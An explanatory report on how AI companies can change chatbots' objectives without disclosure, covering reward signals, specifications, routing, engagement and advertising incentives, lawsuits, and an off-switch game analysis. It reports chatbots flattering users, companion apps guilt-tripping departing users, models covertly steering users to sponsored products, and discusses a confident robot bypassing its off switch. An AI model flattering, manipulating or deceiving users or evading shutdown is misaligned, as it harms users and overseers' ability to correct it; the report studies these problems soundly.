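# Commercial incentives to change an AI system's objectives, and the governance of undisclosed changes

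## What an AI system's objective is and who can change it

Chatbots, coding assistants and similar commercial AI systems run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text in response to requests. The companies that build and run these systems decide the systems' objectives and can change them after release. People outside the company often have no direct way of noticing a change, because the product's name and interface stay the same.

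A system's objective is whatever its makers train or instruct it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users, who type the requests. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while a shop that builds a customer-service bot on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. (OpenAI's documents call such a shop a "developer".) Each company's management answers to a board of directors, which rarely deals with individual changes but appoints the people who do.

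### The places where companies set an objective

The deepest of these places is the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. According to OpenAI's description of its process, staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then have it write answers to prompts, rate those answers, and adjust the model so that highly rated ones become more likely. The rating combines several signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. If a company gives more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, it trains the model more strongly to please users, even though nobody has written that goal down. A release also tends to combine many small adjustments that staff tested separately, so even insiders may struggle to tell afterwards which ones mattered.

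A model specification is the developer's written account of how its model should behave and which instructions take priority. Some developers call theirs a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has revised twice since, ranks instructions in five levels. From highest to lowest, these are root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation; OpenAI's system-level rules; the business customer's instructions; the user's instructions; and guidelines, which even hints from context can override. Under a root rule headed "No other objectives", the model may not pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. For example, if a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should say that the free plan may well be enough.

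According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the specification, a broad group from different departments approves changes, and the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behavior. A change takes effect only once the models have been trained to follow it. The specification covers the model but leaves out much of the product around it, such as memory features and monitoring.

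Changing the system prompt is faster because it requires no training. The prompt consists of standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. These instructions can have more than one layer. OpenAI reserves the right to insert messages above those of its business customers, and acknowledges that the customers may not know these messages exist. Publication can be incomplete even when a company makes an effort. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for the company's Claude models, used in some chats with web search turned off. It omits the versions used when web search is on.

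A company can also change which model answers while leaving every instruction the same. Because models are trained differently, the new one may have a different objective. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with their successors, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Models can also be swapped during a conversation. When an automated filter flags a biology request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead, according to Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards. The filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message, so Anthropic warns users that content they never typed can trigger a switch. Business customers can choose fallback models, but only from a list the vendor permits, according to the documentation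 for testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The least conspicuous part of an AI system's objective is in its settings. Reasoning effort, for instance, controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Whoever lowers it decides how much quality to give up for speed or cost, and that tradeoff is part of the system's objective, even though the change looks purely technical. Users cannot always reverse the choice. After Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding product in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that people on the Pro plan could not change the default in the desktop version of Claude.

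| Place | Who can change it | How fast it takes effect | Record it leaves | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Developer | After new training and a release | Training code, data and test results, held by the developer | Behaviour, and whatever the release notes mention |
| Model specification | Developer | When training catches up, which can take months | Dated versions, public if the developer publishes them | The published text, without the internal detail behind it |
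| System prompt | Deployer; the developer may add a layer above | As soon as the company ships it | Version history in the company's software | Some published versions, often nothing |
| Choice of model | Developer or deployer; the user where a menu allows it | At once, even in mid-conversation | Routing logs, retirement notices | A notice or model name, if the product shows one |
| Settings and filters | Developer or deployer; the user where a menu allows it | At once | Configuration history, filter logs | Menus, notices, refusals, response times |

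The changes in the last three rows matter most when designing controls, because a company that reviews changes only when it launches a newly trained model will miss all of them. Undoing a trained change can also be quick if the old model is still available. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI took 24 hours to roll back a faulty update in 2025.

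### Approval and disclosure

A change to an AI system's objective can be unauthorised, undisclosed, both or neither. It is unauthorised if somebody makes it without the approval the company's own rules require, and undisclosed if the company keeps it from the people it affects.

| | The people affected know | The people affected do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | OpenAI changes the prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's personality and lists the change in its release notes (January 22, 2026). | OpenAI shortens ChatGPT's "Standard" thinking time on January 10, 2026; its release notes list this only under February 4. |
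| **Unauthorised** | xAI announces in May 2025 that someone had altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. | An engineer slips in a reward for answers that favour one politician and tells nobody (an invented case). |

A change can move from the right-hand column to the left if it is disclosed later, as the thinking-time reduction was after about three and a half weeks. Users who relied on the system in the meantime did not know about the change.

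The authorised but undisclosed change is the hardest of the four to govern. Internal controls mostly work by comparing what happened with what the rules allow. They can catch an unauthorised change because, for example, the live prompt differs from the approved one or a log entry is unsigned. If management approves a change but doesn't disclose it, the log is complete and the right person has signed. An internal auditor who checks compliance will find nothing wrong, and an employee who dislikes the change has no breach to report. Users might object to the change on its merits, but they don't know about it.

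The engineer with a favourite politician may well be harder to catch and could do more harm. But once somebody finds the engineer's reward, the company has every reason to remove it, whereas the approved change has a senior person ready to defend it. Silence is a breach only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy requires the company to speak. OpenAI has adopted a partial rule of this kind for its consumer products. It commits to further transparency when it adapts model behaviour "in significant ways", for example through system messages, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

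A company can disclose a change in one place and hide it in another. In June 2026 Hyrax (2026) reported, citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, that the company had built in safeguards against some work on developing frontier AI. These altered the prompt or the model's internal workings without notifying the user. The system card disclosed that such interventions existed, but a programmer who got a worse answer could not tell that one had just happened. Tech Jacks Solutions, relaying other press reports, writes that Anthropic later called this the "wrong tradeoff" and made the intervention visible by openly switching models in chat and giving a reason for refusals in the version for programmers. Both accounts are second-hand, so the details deserve some caution.

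### Changes of objective, capability losses, bugs and side effects

When a coding assistant starts giving short, careless answers, the company may have changed the assistant's objective to favor brevity over thoroughness. Or the company may have kept the objective but made the assistant less able to meet it, for instance by substituting a weaker model. A bug may be making the software do something nobody decided on. Or an instruction may have worked as written but had a side effect nobody wanted.

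Anthropic had nearly the whole set at once in the spring of 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints about its coding assistant to three unrelated changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It explained this in a message inside the product, and reversed it on April 7 after users objected. This was a deliberate trade of some ability for speed.
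- On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working while losing track of why it had done what it did. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on April 20.

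Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one vague decline. Even with the source code and logs, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests, and it took more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug alone. A customer who could see only the answers had little chance of telling a deliberate change from an accident. OpenAI's thinking-time episode combined the two on a smaller scale, when the company cut the Standard setting on purpose and the same update lowered the Extended setting by mistake. To a user, both would have looked like a model that thought for less time.

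An AI system's answer is hard to trace to one cause because it depends on the training, the prompt, which model responded and the settings it ran under. Different causes can produce the same answer, and some variation is chance. Even a company's own staff can disagree about the cause. After the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, one OpenAI employee pointed to a system message with unintended effects and another to the way the company had used feedback from users, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The remedy does not show which explanation was right, because OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts in its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

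A published specification helps somewhat. OpenAI argues that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, which seems right for behaviour the specification covers. But when training has taught a model something that contradicts the specification, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which it may resolve by correcting the behaviour or by rewriting the specification. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its specification therefore needs the old versions as well as the current one.

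Whether something is a change of objective or an accident depends on what people at the company decided and knew, and the evidence for that is in emails, approvals and test results. An accident can also become a change of objective if management discovers a bug, understands it and chooses to leave it running because it is good for business.

### What a buyer takes over from its vendor

Most organisations that use these systems did not train them. A bank that licenses a model writes its own system prompt and trains its staff, but the vendor set the reward signal and the specification before the contract. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control, held by the vendor, the buying organisation and the individual user. Buyers can act on the last two but "neither observe nor control" the first, although their managers remain answerable for the resulting decisions.

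Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how much this matters with 20 business dilemmas. Each had a cautious option, of the kind vendors' training favours, and a commercially attractive alternative. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose between halting production and continuing with monitoring. Park put every dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' returns, a financial crisis and competitors.

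The cleanest comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after post-training. It favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before post-training and in 19 after it. Pressure overturned the cautious majority in 20 of 30 cases before post-training and in 5 of 57 after it. For the two commercial models, pressure overturned it in 15 of 60 cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and in one with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate exercise, Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight corporate decisions. After post-training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time, down from 69%, and customers first 42% of the time, up from 8%.

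Park also works out how far a model's answers must move before its recommendation flips. If $p_0$ is the probability of the cautious answer under neutral wording, the minimum distance to an even split is

$$\kappa_{rev} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{p_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p_0}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is about 0.51 when the model gives the cautious answer 90% of the time and 1.61 at 99%, so a strong default is disproportionately harder to shift. The formula doesn't measure how much the vendor's training allows the model to shift. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the cautious option in every neutral trial, yet under pressure one gave way fifteen times as often as the other, so a buyer has to test a model under pressure to learn how it will respond.

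The experiments used small models, hand-made dilemmas and deliberately simple prompts, so a skilled buyer might change a model's behavior more than Park did. The Llama comparison also doesn't separate the effects of training in values from those of training in following instructions. Many food companies would be pleased with a model that cannot be talked out of halting production. Still, the experiments support the narrower point that the vendor's training sets the default and that a few sentences from the buyer often fail to change it.

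The default can also change after purchase. Buyers who use a model through its programming interface (API) are better protected than users of the consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list changes by date, with each new model under its own name, and the Claude Code problems of 2026 did not affect the API. But in February 2026 OpenAI changed the style and tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and told customers in a short note. Buyers do not have the material they would need to check the changes behind such a note. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI companies keep private: user conversation logs, safety incident reports, the data and methods used to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results.

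## Judging whether a company gains by changing the objective

Even customers who cannot check the reasons for a change can usually work out who would profit from it. Motive is weaker evidence than a log or a test result, since a company may have a strong incentive to bias a system and never do it. But motive can still help an auditor decide where to look first and a director decide which records to request.

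| Motive | How a changed objective pays | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer use and retention | Users return more often and keep subscribing | Launch criteria, A/B test results, staff targets for active users |
| Advertising and sponsored recommendations | A sponsor pays for a mention, a click or a sale | Contracts with advertisers, comparisons of answers with and without a sponsor |
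| Lower computing cost | Each answer uses less hardware time | Cost forecasts attached to a proposal, changes to default settings |
| The owner's political or personal preferences | The owner gets answers he or she likes; the company may earn nothing | Prompt edits, messages from the owner's office, skipped approvals |
| Avoidance of liability | Fewer lawsuits, or cheaper ones | Lawyers' comments on drafts of the specification |

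### Longer use and retention

Many people use chatbots for free and subscribers can cancel, so a consumer AI company's income depends on people coming back. The company can end up with a system that holds people's attention even if nobody asked for that. Staff train several versions, try them on a sample of users and release the one that scores best. If the score includes how often people return, this procedure favours the most habit-forming version, even when no reward signal in training measured usage.

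Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory feature and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

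OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good before launch. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, employees who spend hours talking to each candidate model, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the users who had tried the model liked it, and it later described the decision as "the wrong call".

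*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to four employees, users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version of ChatGPT, which staff called HH. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI still released HH on April 25.

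An auditor would want to reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if nobody raised the channel's discussion in the formal review. In that case the company had the warning, but the people who approved the launch may not have seen it.

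Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's specification discouraged sycophancy. But when the usage figures conflicted with the judgment of the people responsible for tone, the company followed the figures. It later rolled back only to a March version called GG, although Altman's complaint at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic also covered GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

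Of the several fixes OpenAI promised, the most useful for governance is that problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, can now block a launch even when A/B results look good. OpenAI also conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but it does less for users who stay satisfied while the product harms them.

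### Usage targets at OpenAI

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that this was controversial among researchers who saw no reason to care whether people used their demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows that a company cannot treat rising use as a sign that its users are doing well. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use caused the harm, because unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

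In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than before and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside psychiatrists found it safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

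A company can reach a target like this by making a better product. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair defence of the metric, but it is harder to apply to a message that blamed the shortfall on the safer model. A director who wants to know how the staff tried to reach the 5% should ask which changes they proposed and which of those managers rejected.

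### Companion apps

Apps that offer an artificial friend or partner have the clearest motive to retain users, since conversation is the whole product. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 user farewells across six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the companion responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. One of the six apps never did this, so the technology doesn't make the tactic unavoidable.

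The researchers then reproduced the tactics in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones raised the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. The tactics would therefore count as a success for a company that measures session length, but might count as a loss for one that measures how many customers it keeps over a year.

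The study cannot tell whether the apps' makers wrote these farewells into their instructions, rewarded them in training or never noticed them.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI twice loosened its safety rules to keep users engaged.

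The lawyers allege that OpenAI made the first change on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. Until then, ChatGPT had refused outright to discuss self-harm. OpenAI now instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to change or quit the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. On February 12, 2025, according to the lawyers, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They add that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

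Anyone can compare the wording of the published versions, but the motive for changing it is much harder to establish. OpenAI may have had a humane reason to stop refusing, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Adam's growing use is weak evidence that the February text changed anything, since he is one person and a new specification takes time to affect how models behave.

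Motive also matters legally. According to TIME (2025), the amended complaint changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

The case is still in its early stages. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with about a dozen similar suits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI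 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, also dated December 1, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Advertising and sponsored recommendations

A company whose chatbot recommends products can earn money from the sellers. The simplest way is to show a labelled advertisement next to the answer. Changing the answer itself is more lucrative and less visible, and the company can do this with an instruction in the system prompt or by training the model on what sells.

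In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), its January announcement of a first test of ads in the United States, OpenAI said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. They would appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI would not sell users' data to advertisers or show them users' conversations. The test covered the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and excluded users under 18 and topics such as health and politics.

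OpenAI also stated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That is compatible with the goal of 5% more daily users, because someone who opens the app for one minute a day counts as a daily user. To assess such a promise, readers need to know which measure the company has promised not to optimise for and which it still rewards.

Experiments give an idea of what would happen if a company dropped the rule about answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions that favoured a sponsor and requests from users whose interests differed from the sponsor's. Most of the models favoured the company over the user in many situations. In 83% of trials, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

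People also tend to follow such recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people choose a book, some with a conventional search page and some with a chatbot told to promote certain titles. About 61% of those using the chatbot picked a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those using search. Most did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "sponsored" label made little difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten people noticed it.

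An earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), found much the same. Its 179 participants struggled to spot ads embedded in a chatbot's answers, and they rated unlabelled answers containing ads more highly. After the researchers told them about the ads, they called the answers manipulative and less trustworthy.

These researchers tested a practice that OpenAI's rule forbids, so their results are not evidence that ChatGPT breaks the rule. The results do show that a few lines of instruction are enough to make a general-purpose model promote products, and that user complaints are an unreliable way to detect it. A promise about individual answers may also not be enough. If staff chose between candidate models by advertising revenue per conversation, they could end up with one that mentions things to buy more often, even though no advertiser had influenced any particular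 answer.

### Lower computing cost

Every answer uses expensive hardware, and a model that thinks for longer uses more of it. Whether the company gains from shorter or longer output depends on how it charges. A subscriber pays the same each month however long the model thinks, so the company saves money by shortening the thinking. A business customer pays by the amount of text processed, so the company earns more from long answers.

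Even a tiny change can be worth a lot of money. A hypothetical service that gives a billion answers a day would save $1m a day if the change cut the cost of each answer by a tenth of a cent.

There is little proof that companies have quietly made their products worse to save money. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced their models' thinking time early in 2026. Saving money could explain this, but less thinking also makes a product faster, and Anthropic gave speed as its reason. To distinguish the two motives, an auditor needs to read the proposal that staff wrote before the change and check whether it forecast savings.

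### The owner's political or personal preferences

Some owners may want a chatbot to share their opinions, protect their reputation or favour their other companies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 800 million by that November, so even a slight slant in it would reach many people. The public evidence for this motive comes mainly from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, though xAI said the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt was unauthorised.

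This motive is the hardest to judge from financial records. The change may earn nothing, and an owner who controls the company can choose to accept the loss of customers, so an investigator may find no jump in revenue or usage. Approval records are more useful, because a change made to please one person often has no test result or business case attached.

### Avoidance of liability

Fear of lawsuits can make a system safer. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for talk of suicide and offering alerts to parents. These changes can't be credited to the lawsuit alone, because there were other pressures, including press coverage and the company's own research.

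But the same fear can lead a company to protect whoever is best placed to sue. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, make roughly this argument in a suit described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her seizure medication, and that she died in February 2026 after following it. Their lawyers write that the defendants "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". They point out that OpenAI's specification makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives lower authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice.

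The ranking of the two rules is public, but it doesn't show why OpenAI chose it. Reproducing a protected text is comparatively easy to define, whereas a ban on medical advice would also block much useful information. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the report appeared. Its spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

Liability can also discourage a company from testing for risks. If damages rise when a plaintiff proves that the company knew of a risk, a test that reveals the risk creates evidence against the company. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test for this reason. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to test for a well-known problem as severely as a failure to act on a test that found it.

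### When concealment pays

Suppose a hidden change earns a company $2m a month for a year, or $24m in all, and that exposure would cost it $50m in penalties, settlements and lost business. The figures are invented. If $G$ is the gain, $L$ the loss on exposure and $p$ the chance of exposure, the company's expected result in millions of dollars is

$$G - pL = 24 - 50p$$

Concealment is profitable when this is above zero, so when $p$ is below $G/L = 24/50$, or 48%. A company that puts the chance of exposure at 25% expects a net gain of $11.5m. The table shows how the result changes with the penalty and the chance of exposure.

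| Cost if exposed | Concealment pays below | Expected result at 10% chance | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25m | 96% | +$21.5m | +$17.75m | +$11.5m |
| $50m | 48% | +$19m | +$11.5m | −$1m |
| $100m | 24% | +$14m | −$1m | −$26m |
| $250m | 9.6% | −$1m | −$38.5m | −$101m |

Doubling the penalty halves the break-even chance, so a regulator who can't make detection more likely can in principle compensate with heavier penalties. But a fixed penalty deters less the longer the change runs. If it runs for two years, the gain is $48m and the break-even chance rises to 96%. After 25 months, the gain equals the penalty.

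The simple version assumes that the company collects the full year's income even if somebody exposes the change in March. If exposure ends the income, it makes more sense to decide month by month. Each month of silence brings in $2m and risks $50m, so it pays only while the chance of exposure that month is below 4%. Over twelve months, a 4% monthly chance adds up to $1 - 0.96^{12}$, or about 39%, so the threshold for the year is lower than the simple version's 48%.

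Delay, by contrast, makes concealment more attractive. If the company pays the $50m four years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the penalty is worth about $34m today, and concealment is profitable up to a 70% chance of exposure. Lawsuits are slow enough for this to matter, as the Raines case shows. The manager who makes the decision may also have collected a bonus and left by then, in which case the decision depends on what the manager stands to gain or lose rather than what the company does.

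If the company could have announced the same change and still made $15m from it, hiding it adds only $9m, and concealment is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 18%. Companies therefore gain most from hiding changes that customers would reject if they knew about them. When a manager proposes to say nothing, directors can ask how much of the forecast income depends on customers not knowing.

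The real value of $L$ for AI companies is unsettled. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the claims closely follow those against Meta. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, but their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. A public promise thus increases what a company stands to lose by secretly breaking it, so outsiders have good reason to demand written promises.

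OpenAI is contesting liability at a more basic level. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that, in cases over a mass shooting in Florida, the company argued that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, let alone a defective one. If courts agree, one large part of $L$ shrinks. A $50m penalty is also 0.01% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in late 2025. A court order may worry the company more. The eight states want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

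The chance of exposure varies with the type of change. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, so nobody could have hidden it for a year. But most people in the book experiment never noticed the sponsor. Among millions of customers, somebody would probably become suspicious, but they would still have to prove that the company made the change on purpose.

### Business customers, reputation, staff and competition

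A bank that pays for a model gains nothing when the model flatters its clerks or keeps them chatting. Large customers can also run their own tests and negotiate contracts that require notice of changes, which a person on the free plan cannot do. OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of its business plans suggests that it takes business customers' preferences seriously. It is harder to find a public case in which these customers uncovered a hidden change of objective or forced a vendor to reverse one, so the argument for this incentive relies more on reasoning than on documented examples.

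Reputation has a clearer record. OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once about the flattery in the April 2025 update. One got ChatGPT to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The company decided to withdraw the update that Sunday, two days after finishing the rollout. But reputational pressure depends on what users notice and dislike. It led OpenAI to withdraw an embarrassingly flattering model, and a few months later it put pressure on the company to make a safer model warmer.

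Employees notice more than outsiders do. In 2020 OpenAI's policy researchers looked into Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, and some argued that supplying it was too risky. Gretchen Krueger tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. The Times's reporting does not establish that the researchers' objections led to these decisions. In 2025 the Model Behavior team objected to HH and was overruled, and Altman announced that he would lift the ban on erotic conversations for adults.

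Staff may have more influence on whether a change is exposed than on the decision to make it. Much of what the public knows about HH and the Code Orange comes from employees, some of whom spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Any manager planning a quiet change at a company of that size has to consider that anyone who can read the Slack channel might disclose it.

Competition can discourage bad changes, because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, but in the documented cases it mostly encouraged such changes. Turley cited competitive pressure when he set out to win back users put off by the safer model's shortcomings. As the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, the Raines alleged in their original complaint that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. Customers can only reward qualities they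 can compare. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process, but few people choosing between the two companies' chatbots in the meantime would have known to ask about such testing.

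## Judging whether a company would shut down a system it profits from

A company that learns its AI system is doing harm can repair it, leave it running or shut it down. Shutdown means stopping all or part of a system's training, internal use or public service. It usually costs the company more than the alternatives, and in most cases the company decides whether to do it. Anyone who relies on a shutdown arrangement therefore needs to know when the company would have a reason to shut the system down.

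### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) works out when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of the action's value to a human, $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to get the best result for the human, so both players receive the same payoff.

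| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Announce and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot sees a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it costs her 10 (the figures are invented). Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. With a human who always chooses correctly, the general formula for this gain is

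$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off (6 in the example), and the second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once (4). Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch.

The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more certain that the action is good. At 99% confidence it gains only 0.1, and human error can turn that into a loss. If the human makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, the robot with 60% confidence still gains 3 by waiting, but the one with 99% confidence loses 0.9 and does better to bypass the human. Sometimes a robot should be designed to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

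### The share of the harm that the company bears

The robot lets the human switch it off because any loss to the human also counts as a loss for the robot. But a company's result depends on its revenue and on the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

Suppose a product has $100m of revenue at stake and will do $600m of harm to other people if it keeps running. If the company expects to bear a share $s$ of that harm, it stops only when

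$$s \times 600 > 100, \quad \text{so} \quad s > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

or about 16.7%. At a share of 10%, the company takes in $100m, pays $60m and comes out $40m ahead, while other people bear the remaining $540m. Better evidence of the harm would not change its decision, because the company in this example already accepts the $600m figure. The robot in the off-switch game would stop as soon as it learned that the harm exceeded the benefit.

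The share of the harm that a company expects to bear depends partly on the courts. If victims have a 25% chance of winning and a win recovers half their losses, the company expects to bear 12.5% and keeps the system running. Customers who leave in protest raise the share. Limited assets reduce it, because a start-up with $80m can lose at most $80m, which is less than the revenue it would give up by shutting down. If shutting down would save a company $40m in computing costs, it gives up only $60m, and the threshold for shutting down falls to 10%.

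People who want the company to stop therefore have to change these numbers or give the decision to someone who does not depend on the revenue.

### Shlegeris's argument

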